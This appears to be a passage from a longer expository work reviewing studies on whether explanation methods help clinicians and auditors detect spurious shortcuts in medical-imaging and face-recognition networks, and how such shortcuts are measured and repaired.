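Nobody knows all the shortcuts a real network has learned, so it is hard to measure how well an auditor finds them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore trained networks to rely on shortcuts that the researchers had chosen. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag on the X-rays.

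The researchers used hand X-rays, which show how far a child's bones have developed, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each faulty training set, they added a signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. On the hand X-rays, the signal marked children who had not yet reached puberty.

To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it placed in other classes, added the signal and counted how many moved to the marked class:

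spurious score = (images that move to the marked class) / (images tested)

If the tag moves 180 of 200 X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then compared saliency maps from four methods with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. Two random images score close to 0 on their similarity measure. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they highlighted the tag. For the blurred background, the maps scored between 0.13 and 0.21, so an auditor would probably have missed the blur even while looking for it.

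The maps also highlighted the tag for a sound network that ignored it, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal map. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the tag, but it is a reason to test the network, for instance by swapping tags between images as DeGrave and colleagues did.

An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those images, three of the four methods produced different maps for the faulty and sound networks, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' scale. But an auditor usually has no sound network to compare against, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The fourth method, guided backpropagation, was the best at highlighting a visible tag, but its maps for the two networks were very similar (0.75).

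### A clinical checklist that misses the fault

Adebayo and colleagues also tried TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to concepts that people choose. For the hand X-rays, they chose six regions that radiologists inspect to estimate bone age, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. A board-certified radiologist marked these regions in the example images.

When the researchers added the tag or the stripes to the list of concepts, TCAV detected the network's reliance on them. It detected the blur poorly even when they tested for it. With only the six clinical concepts, the scores of the faulty and sound networks didn't differ significantly. A test on so few concepts could miss a small difference, but an auditor with a sensible clinical checklist would have had no obvious reason to reject the faulty network. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

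Another method ranks the training images by how much they influenced the network's answer for a new image. If the new image has a tag, the top-ranked images for a faulty network tend to have tags too, which an alert auditor could notice. But a common quality score for this method counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the new one, and the faulty network, which had a planted shortcut, scored higher than the sound one.

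### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others didn't. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), with these median results:

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
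|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when people don't know what to look for. The table supports a slightly milder conclusion, because all three explanations lowered the unwarned participants' rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, drops that the paper marks as statistically significant. The explanations made people hesitate, but not enough to keep a faulty classifier out of a hospital. The influential training images also made people hesitate about the sound classifier.

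These participants were judging pictures of dogs, so the result may not apply to radiologists. A radiologist knows that a hospital tag has no medical meaning and might object sooner to a model that relies on one. Medical training would probably help less if the model relied on a slightly blurred background.

### Faults that nobody suspects

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It tests whether explanations differ between networks with and without a shortcut. This is a fair way to compare explanation methods, but a person looking at a single network may not notice a difference that a computer can measure between two.

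ACE groups pieces of images without a list of concepts, but it can identify the tag as a concept only if its first step, which cuts up the images, separates the tag from its surroundings. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this step, it separated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The difficulty remains. *Mask of Truth* (2025) notes that techniques for detecting biases in medical networks often look for a single type of bias and depend on prior knowledge or labels of it. Rahman and colleagues' 2026 tests of melanoma classifiers also had known answers, but the methods selected signs from a fixed list, and no dermatologist had to find an unexpected one.

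Adebayo and colleagues didn't test counterfactual images or sparse autoencoders, which are better suited to finding things nobody has thought of. When dermatologists described altered skin images for DeGrave and colleagues, they mentioned hair and a pinker colour unprompted. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many other shortcuts the classifiers used, so we can't tell from the study how many the dermatologists missed.

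Researchers could test whether seeing features helps people catch a faulty model by planting a shortcut in one. They could train a melanoma classifier on photographs in which a ruler appears mostly beside malignant moles, and confirm that adding a ruler changes its prediction. They could then show altered images to dermatologists who don't know about the ruler and count how many mention it. The test would also need a sound classifier, so that dermatologists couldn't do well by objecting to everything.

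### Naming the signs for dermatologists

During a consultation, an explanation is useful if it improves the decision about one patient. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a classifier that diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two signs of the disease. It describes the signs in words and outlines them on the image. It was trained on 3,611 images of moles and melanomas in which fourteen dermatologists had labelled these signs. The researchers avoided coloured heatmaps because the dermatologists they consulted said heatmaps obscured the mole.

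In the study's three phases, clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and the signs. The comparison with unaided diagnosis includes 109 of the 116 clinicians who completed the last two phases.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
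| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the classifier's diagnosis alone clearly made clinicians more accurate. Adding the signs raised accuracy further, but that gain could easily be due to chance. With the signs, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the classifier by about 18%. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points, though this could also be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9).

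Explanations can make a clinician agree with a classifier more often without making the clinician much more accurate. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 moles correctly, and its explanations persuade a clinician to accept two more of its right answers and one more of its wrong ones. The clinician now agrees with it on three more moles and may reasonably feel surer, but the clinician's accuracy rises by only one point, and the clinician catches one fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

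When a clinician and the classifier both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician tended to trust the classifier slightly more if it named the signs the clinician had chosen earlier (a correlation of 0.23). The classifier also displayed how certain it was, to warn clinicians about doubtful diagnoses. They seem to have given this little weight, since their trust averaged 6.95 out of 10 when the classifier was certain and 6.96 when it wasn't.

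### The same images with an eye tracker

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the classifier's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with an explanation as well. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

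The gain is statistically significant but small. With eight melanomas and eight harmless moles, each correct answer adds 6.25 percentage points to a dermatologist's score, so the average gain was less than half a correct answer per dermatologist.

Some of the effect may not come from the explanations. The dermatologists saw the same images twice, always without explanations the first time, and the second look alone might have helped. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which physicians were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, which makes memory a less likely cause. A comparison group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown whether the second look helped.

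They suggest several reasons why this study found a significant gain when the earlier one didn't. The new classifier was more accurate, and the dermatologists didn't have to rate their confidence and trust after every image. The system also showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the older one showed every sign it predicted, including doubtful ones. If this last reason is right, showing fewer signs would be better than showing all of them.

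Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked more carefully when they disagreed with the classifier. With the diagnosis alone, their eyes paused on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. In cases where the classifier was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations, so there is no sign that explanations made dermatologists more suspicious of wrong answers in particular.

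### Heatmaps that should have given the model away

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave clinicians deliberately bad models. Their trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described by The Hospitalist, involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

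Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Their accuracy without any AI was 73.0%, and the reported changes from that baseline give these results:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model's heatmaps clearly showed that it was looking in the wrong place. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that responded to low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers expected clinicians to notice such faults and ignore the model's predictions. But the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps recovered only 2.3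 of those points, which could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, and even at the top of that range, the heatmaps would have undone only about two thirds of the harm.

Most of the harm was a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. A clinician has to work out from a coloured patch over a bone that the model is using the patient's age to predict pneumonia, while also reading the case notes and the X-ray. These clinicians weren't radiologists, who might have found a highlighted bone odder. But non-radiologists are also likely to use such a tool, since they often have to read a chest X-ray before a specialist can.

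### Explanations that speed up agreement

In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. The advice was right for about three quarters of the cases. Some physicians saw a box around the abnormality, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds of explanation, so neither contained information about a real network.

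When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither kind of explanation protected them from bad advice, but the experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether physicians did better or worse with boxes than with advice alone.

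Physicians spent about 20 seconds on the advice, and a few seconds less with boxes than with comparison images. They also agreed with the advice faster when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't rate either explanation as significantly more useful, so asking them which they preferred wouldn't have revealed the effect.

Written explanations can also affect whether people catch a model's mistakes. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists received advice from a large language model. The radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed several possible diagnoses, a format familiar from their own work.

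### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven imaging studies. Higher trust helps if clinicians trust an accurate model too little, but it does harm if the model is faulty. A study therefore has to include wrong answers from the model to show whether an explanation is useful.

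The best-known test of counterfactual images in this area also measured opinions. The developers of GANterfactual, a generator of such images, randomly assigned 118 people, none of them medical experts, to see either its images or one of two kinds of heatmap. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, the counterfactual images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

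The same review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In another of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. As in the first melanoma study, most of the improvement came from the prediction.

One exception is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw a model's predictions with explanations had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the predictions. The two groups were separate, so the gain can't come from seeing the same images twice. Both had a disease detection rate of 90.4%, so the explanations presumably helped with the healthy patients, where accuracy would have risen from about 68%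 to 77%. An explanation can help a radiologist dismiss a false alarm if it points to a spot where there is plainly nothing wrong.

That kind of mistake is much easier to catch than a model's reliance on the patient's age. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of AI for judging how far a cancer has spread, found a similar limit in interviews with users. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and find local errors, but not judge the logic behind the overall stage. Users most trusted the type that best matched clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort to follow.

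A heatmap shows a clinician an area to check but doesn't name a sign to look for. Chanda and colleagues point out that a dermatologist who finds a genuine sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will assume, perhaps wrongly, that the classifier used it. If the classifier names the sign, the dermatologist can look for it and disagree if it is missing.

A classifier that can name only signs of melanoma cannot report that a ruler in the photo influenced it. If the ruler makes it report "black dots at the edge", the dermatologist may notice that there are no dots but won't learn that the ruler caused the mistake and can cause it again with other patients. If the mole happens to have such dots, the explanation will look correct even though the classifier was responding to the ruler.

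Chanda and colleagues checked whether their 2024 classifier used shortcuts outside the mole. On average, its saliency maps were 35.9 times as strong inside the mole as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary network. They take this as evidence that their classifier relies less on spurious signals. However, they had trained it partly to make these same maps match the areas that dermatologists had outlined. Checking whether its predictions change when rulers or hair are added or removed would be a more independent test.

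### The case against relying on explanations

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that medicine should not rely on current explanation methods to make AI trustworthy. According to Chanda and colleagues' summary of the argument, thorough testing on both the developers' own data and outside data can address worries about a model's reliability without the problems of explanations.

*To explain or not to explain?* points out that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause, and cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, says that many explanations are unstable, don't closely match what the model computes and have had too little clinical testing. It argues that they may add to the uncertainty already present in the model.

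The reader studies give the objection much support. The clinicians in Jabbour's study still followed the model when its explanation showed the fault. A hospital that installed the same biased model with heatmaps could not have relied on its staff to catch the errors.

But testing can also miss faults. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses a model that predicts which patients with pneumonia are likely to die. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care and survived more often. Accuracy tests at hospitals with the same policy would have confirmed the pattern. But if a doctor used the prediction to send a patient with asthma home, that patient would miss the intensive care that had helped earlier patients survive.

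*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives another example, an intensive-care model in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. If a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could become unreliable even though its patients' health had not changed. A person who sees either of these features in a list can recognise the problem at once.

These are examples of auditing a model, which differs from explaining a single case. An auditor can compare many patients, change one input at a time and ask a colleague why asthma would be protective, but a clinician with 20 seconds can't. Chanda and colleagues similarly say that analysing concepts across a whole dataset suits quality assurance, while a diagnosis needs an explanation of the individual mole. They still think explaining individual cases is worthwhile, because clinicians won't benefit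 from a good model they don't trust.

The distinction answers much of the objection, but the planted shortcuts show that audits fail too. "Asthma" and "priest's visit" were already named in the patients' records, whereas an image network's features have no names until someone finds them. Even when given explanations, Adebayo's participants mostly didn't reject the faulty classifier. Examining features is therefore best supported as an addition to testing at other hospitals, done by people who have time to follow up anything odd with an experiment. There is much less evidence that showing features to busy clinicians works as a safeguard.

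### Face recognition

It isn't clear whether anyone has run a comparable test with facial examiners. Teotia and colleagues planted eyeglasses as a shortcut in networks that judge gender, but they themselves analysed the units and didn't ask other people to find the fault. The "inpainting game" of Williford and colleagues has known answers for face recognition, but it scores explanation methods rather than the people who use them.

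It would be fairly easy to test whether explanations help examiners catch a faulty face-recognition network. Researchers could train a network on photographs in which each person always appears against the same background, and confirm that changing the background changes the match. They could then show examiners matches with and without explanations, and see who notices that the network is relying on the background. A second test could measure whether the same explanations help examiners reject false matches or lead them to accept more of them, as a "same person" label does.

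## Acting on an expert's objection

After a dermatologist finds band-aids among a melanoma classifier's features, someone still has to fix the fault. They have to find the images that contain band-aids, measure how much the output depends on them, and change the data or the network. Then they have to test the network again, because a repair can fail or damage something useful.

### Finding the images that carry the cue

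The dermatologist may have seen a dozen band-aids, but ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images, has 25,331 pictures. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe how to find the rest. They train a concept activation vector v on the known examples and give every image a score:

s = a · v

Here a is the image's list of activations in one layer. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and fit v again.

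The choice of layer matters a lot. For pacemakers on chest X-rays, the scores had an AUC of 0.70 in the fourth layer of VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 0.98 in the tenth, where the best single unit reached 0.91. The scores also revealed images with rulers and pacemakers that nobody had labelled.

If no expert has objected yet, software can group images by which of the network's units most influenced its answer, then show experts the unusual groups. An unusual group may reflect a genuine sign of disease that the network rarely uses, rather than a fault. The method can also miss a misleading cue that dominates a whole class, because that cue may not look unusual.

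### Measuring how much the output depends on it

The next step is to add the cue to images that don't have it and see how much accuracy drops. In a controlled test, Pahde's group added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma images in the training set. A ResNet50 network trained on these images correctly classified 87% of test images without the circle. When the researchers added the circle to every test image, the network's accuracy fell to 28%.

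Real cues are harder to add. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) cut band-aids out of some photographs and pasted them onto others. A pasted band-aid may cover part of the mole, so even a perfectly repaired network could lose some accuracy. Pasting a patch of plain skin of the same shape in the same place would show how much of any drop in accuracy comes from covering the mole.

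### Changing the data or adding a penalty

The simplest repair is to remove the affected images and retrain the network. This requires access to the full training set and discards the other information in those images. Another option is to add the cue at random to images of every class, so that it no longer predicts the class.

A developer can also keep the images and penalise the network for using the cue:

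loss = classification error + λ × dependence on the cue

One version of the penalty measures dependence by how much the output changes when the cue's pixels change, so it needs a mask that marks those pixels. Another measures how much the output changes when the activations move along the direction v, which works for cues without a location, such as an X-ray's overall brightness. The penalty does nothing if its weight λ is too small, and the network may also unlearn valid evidence if λ is too large.

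Software can draw the masks by tracing v back to the pixels, but the result may not match what a person would outline. For the black circle, the masks covered only its border, because the networks responded to the border and not to the dark area around the image.

### Removing a direction

The third repair needs no retraining. It removes the cue's direction from the activations each time the network processes an image:

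x' = x − (x · v)v

Here x is the list of activations, v has length 1, and x · v is the amount of x that lies along v.

Take the tissue patch from the earlier example of a sparse autoencoder. Its embedding was (2.6, 0.8), the sum of 2 × (1, 0) for lymphocytes and 1 × (0.6, 0.8) for a tissue fold. To remove the fold, set v = (0.6, 0.8):

x · v = 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2

x' = (2.6, 0.8) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96)

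The fold contributed only 1, but the projection removed 2.2, because the lymphocyte direction partly overlaps with the fold direction. A patch with the same lymphocytes and no fold, (2, 0), also ends up at (1.28, −0.96). The projection has therefore removed the difference between the two patches, as intended. But the first number, which should be 2 for these lymphocytes, is now 1.28 for both.

*Reveal to Revise* reduces this damage by setting the amount along v to its average for images without the cue, instead of to zero. If that average is 1.2, both patches return to (2, 0). But the method would still change a patch with twice as many lymphocytes and no fold from (4, 0) to (3.28, −0.96). A later variant therefore applies the projection only to images that seem to contain the cue.

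### How well the repairs worked

These are the 2025 results for the black circle. Each cell gives the accuracy on images without the circle, then with it:

| Repair | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, 25% | 87%, 28% | 81%, 27% |
| Penalty on pixels | 82%, 73% | 84%, 51% | 77%, 59% |
| Penalty on direction | 82%, 64% | 86%, 76% | 81%, 31% |
| Projection | 42%, 58% | 82%, 59% | 81%, 30% |
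| Projection only if the cue is detected | 84%, 59% | 87%, 60% | 81%, 30% |

No repair was best for all three networks. Projection halved VGG16's accuracy on ordinary images, which would be unacceptable in a clinic, but applying it selectively avoided nearly all of that loss. On images with the circle, the penalty on direction worked better than both kinds of projection for the two convolutional networks, probably because retraining lets a network learn to use other evidence in place of what it has lost.

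The vision transformer is the most worrying case. After training with the penalty on direction, its measured sensitivity to v was 0.00, but its accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. Information about the circle must have reached the output by some route other than v, so an auditor who checked only the sensitivity would have wrongly concluded that the network was repaired.

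The same thing can happen with any cue that affects an image in several ways. A ruler might also be associated with a particular camera, a closer view or a hospital's lighting. If the network stops responding to the ruler's markings, it can still use these other features.

The real cues in the 2023 study had smaller effects. Pahde and colleagues penalised a VGG-16 network for using ink marks, then band-aids, then rulers, keeping each penalty in place so that the network wouldn't relearn that cue.

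| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1% | 79.9% |
| Ink marks added | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Band-aids added | 71.5% | 74.5% |
| Rulers added | 68.7% | 71.8% |

The saliency maps improved much more than the accuracy did. The share of the map that fell on band-aids dropped from 45.5% to 15.7%, while accuracy on images with band-aids rose by three points. The penalty acts on a quantity closely related to a saliency map, so a cleaner map is weak evidence that the network's behaviour has changed.

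Maps can also mislead by failing to show an improvement. In a test with planted text, the researchers retrained an EfficientNet network while adding the text's direction to the activations of every image. Its accuracy on images with the text rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the share of the map on the text hardly changed (63.9% before and 65.6% after), so someone judging by the maps alone would have rejected the better network. Its accuracy on the original images fell from 90.8% to 87.3%.

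### Checking a skin classifier against the ABCDE rule

Experts can also object to many units at once if software first sorts them. The tool SemanticLens sorts units by comparing each one with a written list of valid and invalid concepts (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*).

The tool takes the images that activate a unit most, crops them to the relevant part, embeds them with a vision-language model, and averages the embeddings to represent the unit. It then measures the cosine similarity between this average and the embedding of each phrase on the list, and subtracts the average's similarity to an empty phrase. A person inspects any unit that matches nothing on the list.

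The researchers applied SemanticLens to a VGG-16 network that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. They took most of the concepts they counted as valid from the ABCDE rule, a guide to recognising melanoma by asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The network had units for a blue-white veil and irregular streaks, but also for rulers, blue band-aids and red skin. Red skin and band-aids counted strongly towards "other", while rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma than towards "other".

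A vision-language model trained on skin images did the matching, and no dermatologist confirmed the labels. Some of the phrases, such as "growing" and "changing", can't be confirmed from a single photograph.

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they switched off 40 of the 512 units in the penultimate layer. In the other, they removed the affected training images and retrained the network with artificial versions of the cues added at random. Both made the network slightly more accurate on images without the cues, and accuracy on melanomas rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

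But switching off the units barely reduced the network's sensitivity to the cues. When the researchers tinted images red, the network's accuracy on the other conditions still fell by more than 20 percentage points. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity. The remaining 472 units evidently carried information about redness, even though none had seemed worth removing.

### Masking a scanner's features

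In pathology, the unwanted cue often comes from the scanner or from how the laboratory prepared the tissue. Pathologists identified the tissue-fold features in PICASSO's dictionary, and switching those features off made a classifier much more accurate. EXPOSE, a method by Witte and colleagues, looks for such features without a pathologist.

The researchers used 8,141 small samples of prostate tissue, each digitised on two scanners. A foundation model turned the images into embeddings of 768 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder expanded these into 3,840 features. Because the tissue was the same, differences between the two sets of images had to come mainly from the scanners. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart and set the features that most strongly indicated the second scanner to zero. Using only images from the first scanner, they then trained another classifier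 to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

| Test images | Original embedding | All features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two scanners | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Four unseen sets (average) | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

The numbers are AUCs, and the differences are small. On the two scanners, most of the gain came from the autoencoder, before any masking. On the unseen sets, which differed in how the tissue was prepared or scanned, the method beat the original embedding only after masking 3,500 of the 3,840 features. On one of the four sets, the method did worse than the original embedding at every setting in the table (0.586 at best, compared with 0.605).

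It's hard to believe that 91% of the features were specific to a scanner. The ranking apparently runs from features that indicate the second scanner to features that indicate the first, so the 340 that survived would be the most typical of the first scanner. The four unseen sets seem to be variants of that scanner's images, which might explain why those features worked well on them. A classifier with only 340 inputs may also generalise better whatever the inputs are. Masking 3,500 features at random and comparing the predictions would test this.

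Some of the features that distinguished the scanners responded to the background, and others responded to tissue. A pathologist might want to keep some of the tissue features. Witte and colleagues leave expert review of the features to future work.

### Suppressing sex or age in a face template

In face recognition, the objection usually concerns privacy. A border agency may need to match travellers, but its stored templates don't need to reveal the travellers' sex or age. Todorov and colleagues describe several methods that alter templates to hide such attributes. PFRNet separates selected attributes from identity and removes them. Multi-IVE and ASPECD extend the idea to several attributes at once or to attributes with more than two categories. Unlike SCOUT's edits, these methods hide only attributes that someone chose in advance.

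Suppression affects matching because people of the same sex do look more alike. Suppose a method removes one direction for sex from two templates, a and b, and rescales both to length 1. If their components in that direction are p and q, the new similarity is:

(a · b − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

With a match threshold of 0.25, three pairs might change like this:

| Pair | p and q | Similarity before | Similarity after |
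|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of one woman | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Two different women | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| A woman and a man | 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The method loses a true match and removes a false one, but it also creates a false match between a woman and a man, which a human reviewer would probably catch at once. Most pairs are further from the threshold than these, so overall accuracy can fall only slightly, as it did with SCOUT's single-direction edits. But sex probably affects many directions, and removing more of them would reduce accuracy further.

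Even then, the attribute may be recoverable. In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021), Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues compared protected templates with templates from a small database of people whose sex they knew, protected in the same way. They guessed each person's sex from the most similar templates in the database, and up to about 90% of their guesses were correct.

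The attack works because a protected template must still work for matching. Templates from two photographs of the same woman must remain similar, and a stranger who closely resembles her is usually a woman too. A developer who claims to have removed an attribute should therefore test the claim with this attack and with a new classifier trained on the protected templates. An old classifier's failure is weak evidence that the attribute is gone, because that classifier was trained on unprotected templates.

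### When the expert may be wrong

An expert can reject a feature that carries real information. *Reveal to Revise* found that networks estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands used the letter "L", which radiologists place beside the hand to mark the side. The images had been scaled so that all hands were about the same size, which made the letter look larger next to a small child's hand. The size of the letter therefore indicated the hand's actual size.

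Hand size does help to predict age, so removing the letter discards true information. Removing it is probably still right, because doctors often request a bone-age test when a child is unusually small or tall, and for those children hand size could lead to the wrong answer.

Red skin around a mole is a less clear case. It may come from the camera's colour settings, but it can also be a sign of inflammation, which could help identify some of the conditions in the "other" group. Dreyer's team listed red skin as an invalid concept before testing whether it was informative.

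Experts should be even more cautious about rejecting unfamiliar features. If pathologists had dismissed clumps of tumour cells next to fat as an odd grouping of patches, they would have missed a feature that later predicted survival in new patients. A developer could keep a rejected feature on record and test it on patients from other hospitals. If it still predicts the outcome there after the developer accounts for scanners, age and other likely explanations, the experts should reconsider. A shortcut that exists at every hospital would also pass some of these tests, so experts still need a medical explanation before they can settle the question.

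### What medical-device regulators ask for

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guiding principles titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agencies ask developers to communicate clearly what a device is for, how they developed it, how well it performs and, "when available", the logic behind its results, so a developer who can't explain the logic can still follow the principles. In their 2021 principles on good machine-learning practice, the same agencies call for experts from several fields throughout a product's life, but don't say that those experts should examine learned features.

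The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that developers describe the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, the sources of their data, and how performance varies between patient groups. Testing by group could expose a shortcut that harms one group more than another, but it could easily miss one based on a band-aid or a ruler in the image, because these don't define a group of patients.

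None of these documents calls for clinicians to review the features a network has learned. A developer could submit such a review as supporting evidence but could follow the recommendations without one.

Repairing a device already on the market may require regulatory review, because retraining can change how it performs. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA describes a "predetermined change control plan", in which a developer specifies future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The plan may not cover a shortcut that nobody expected, so repairing it could require a new review.
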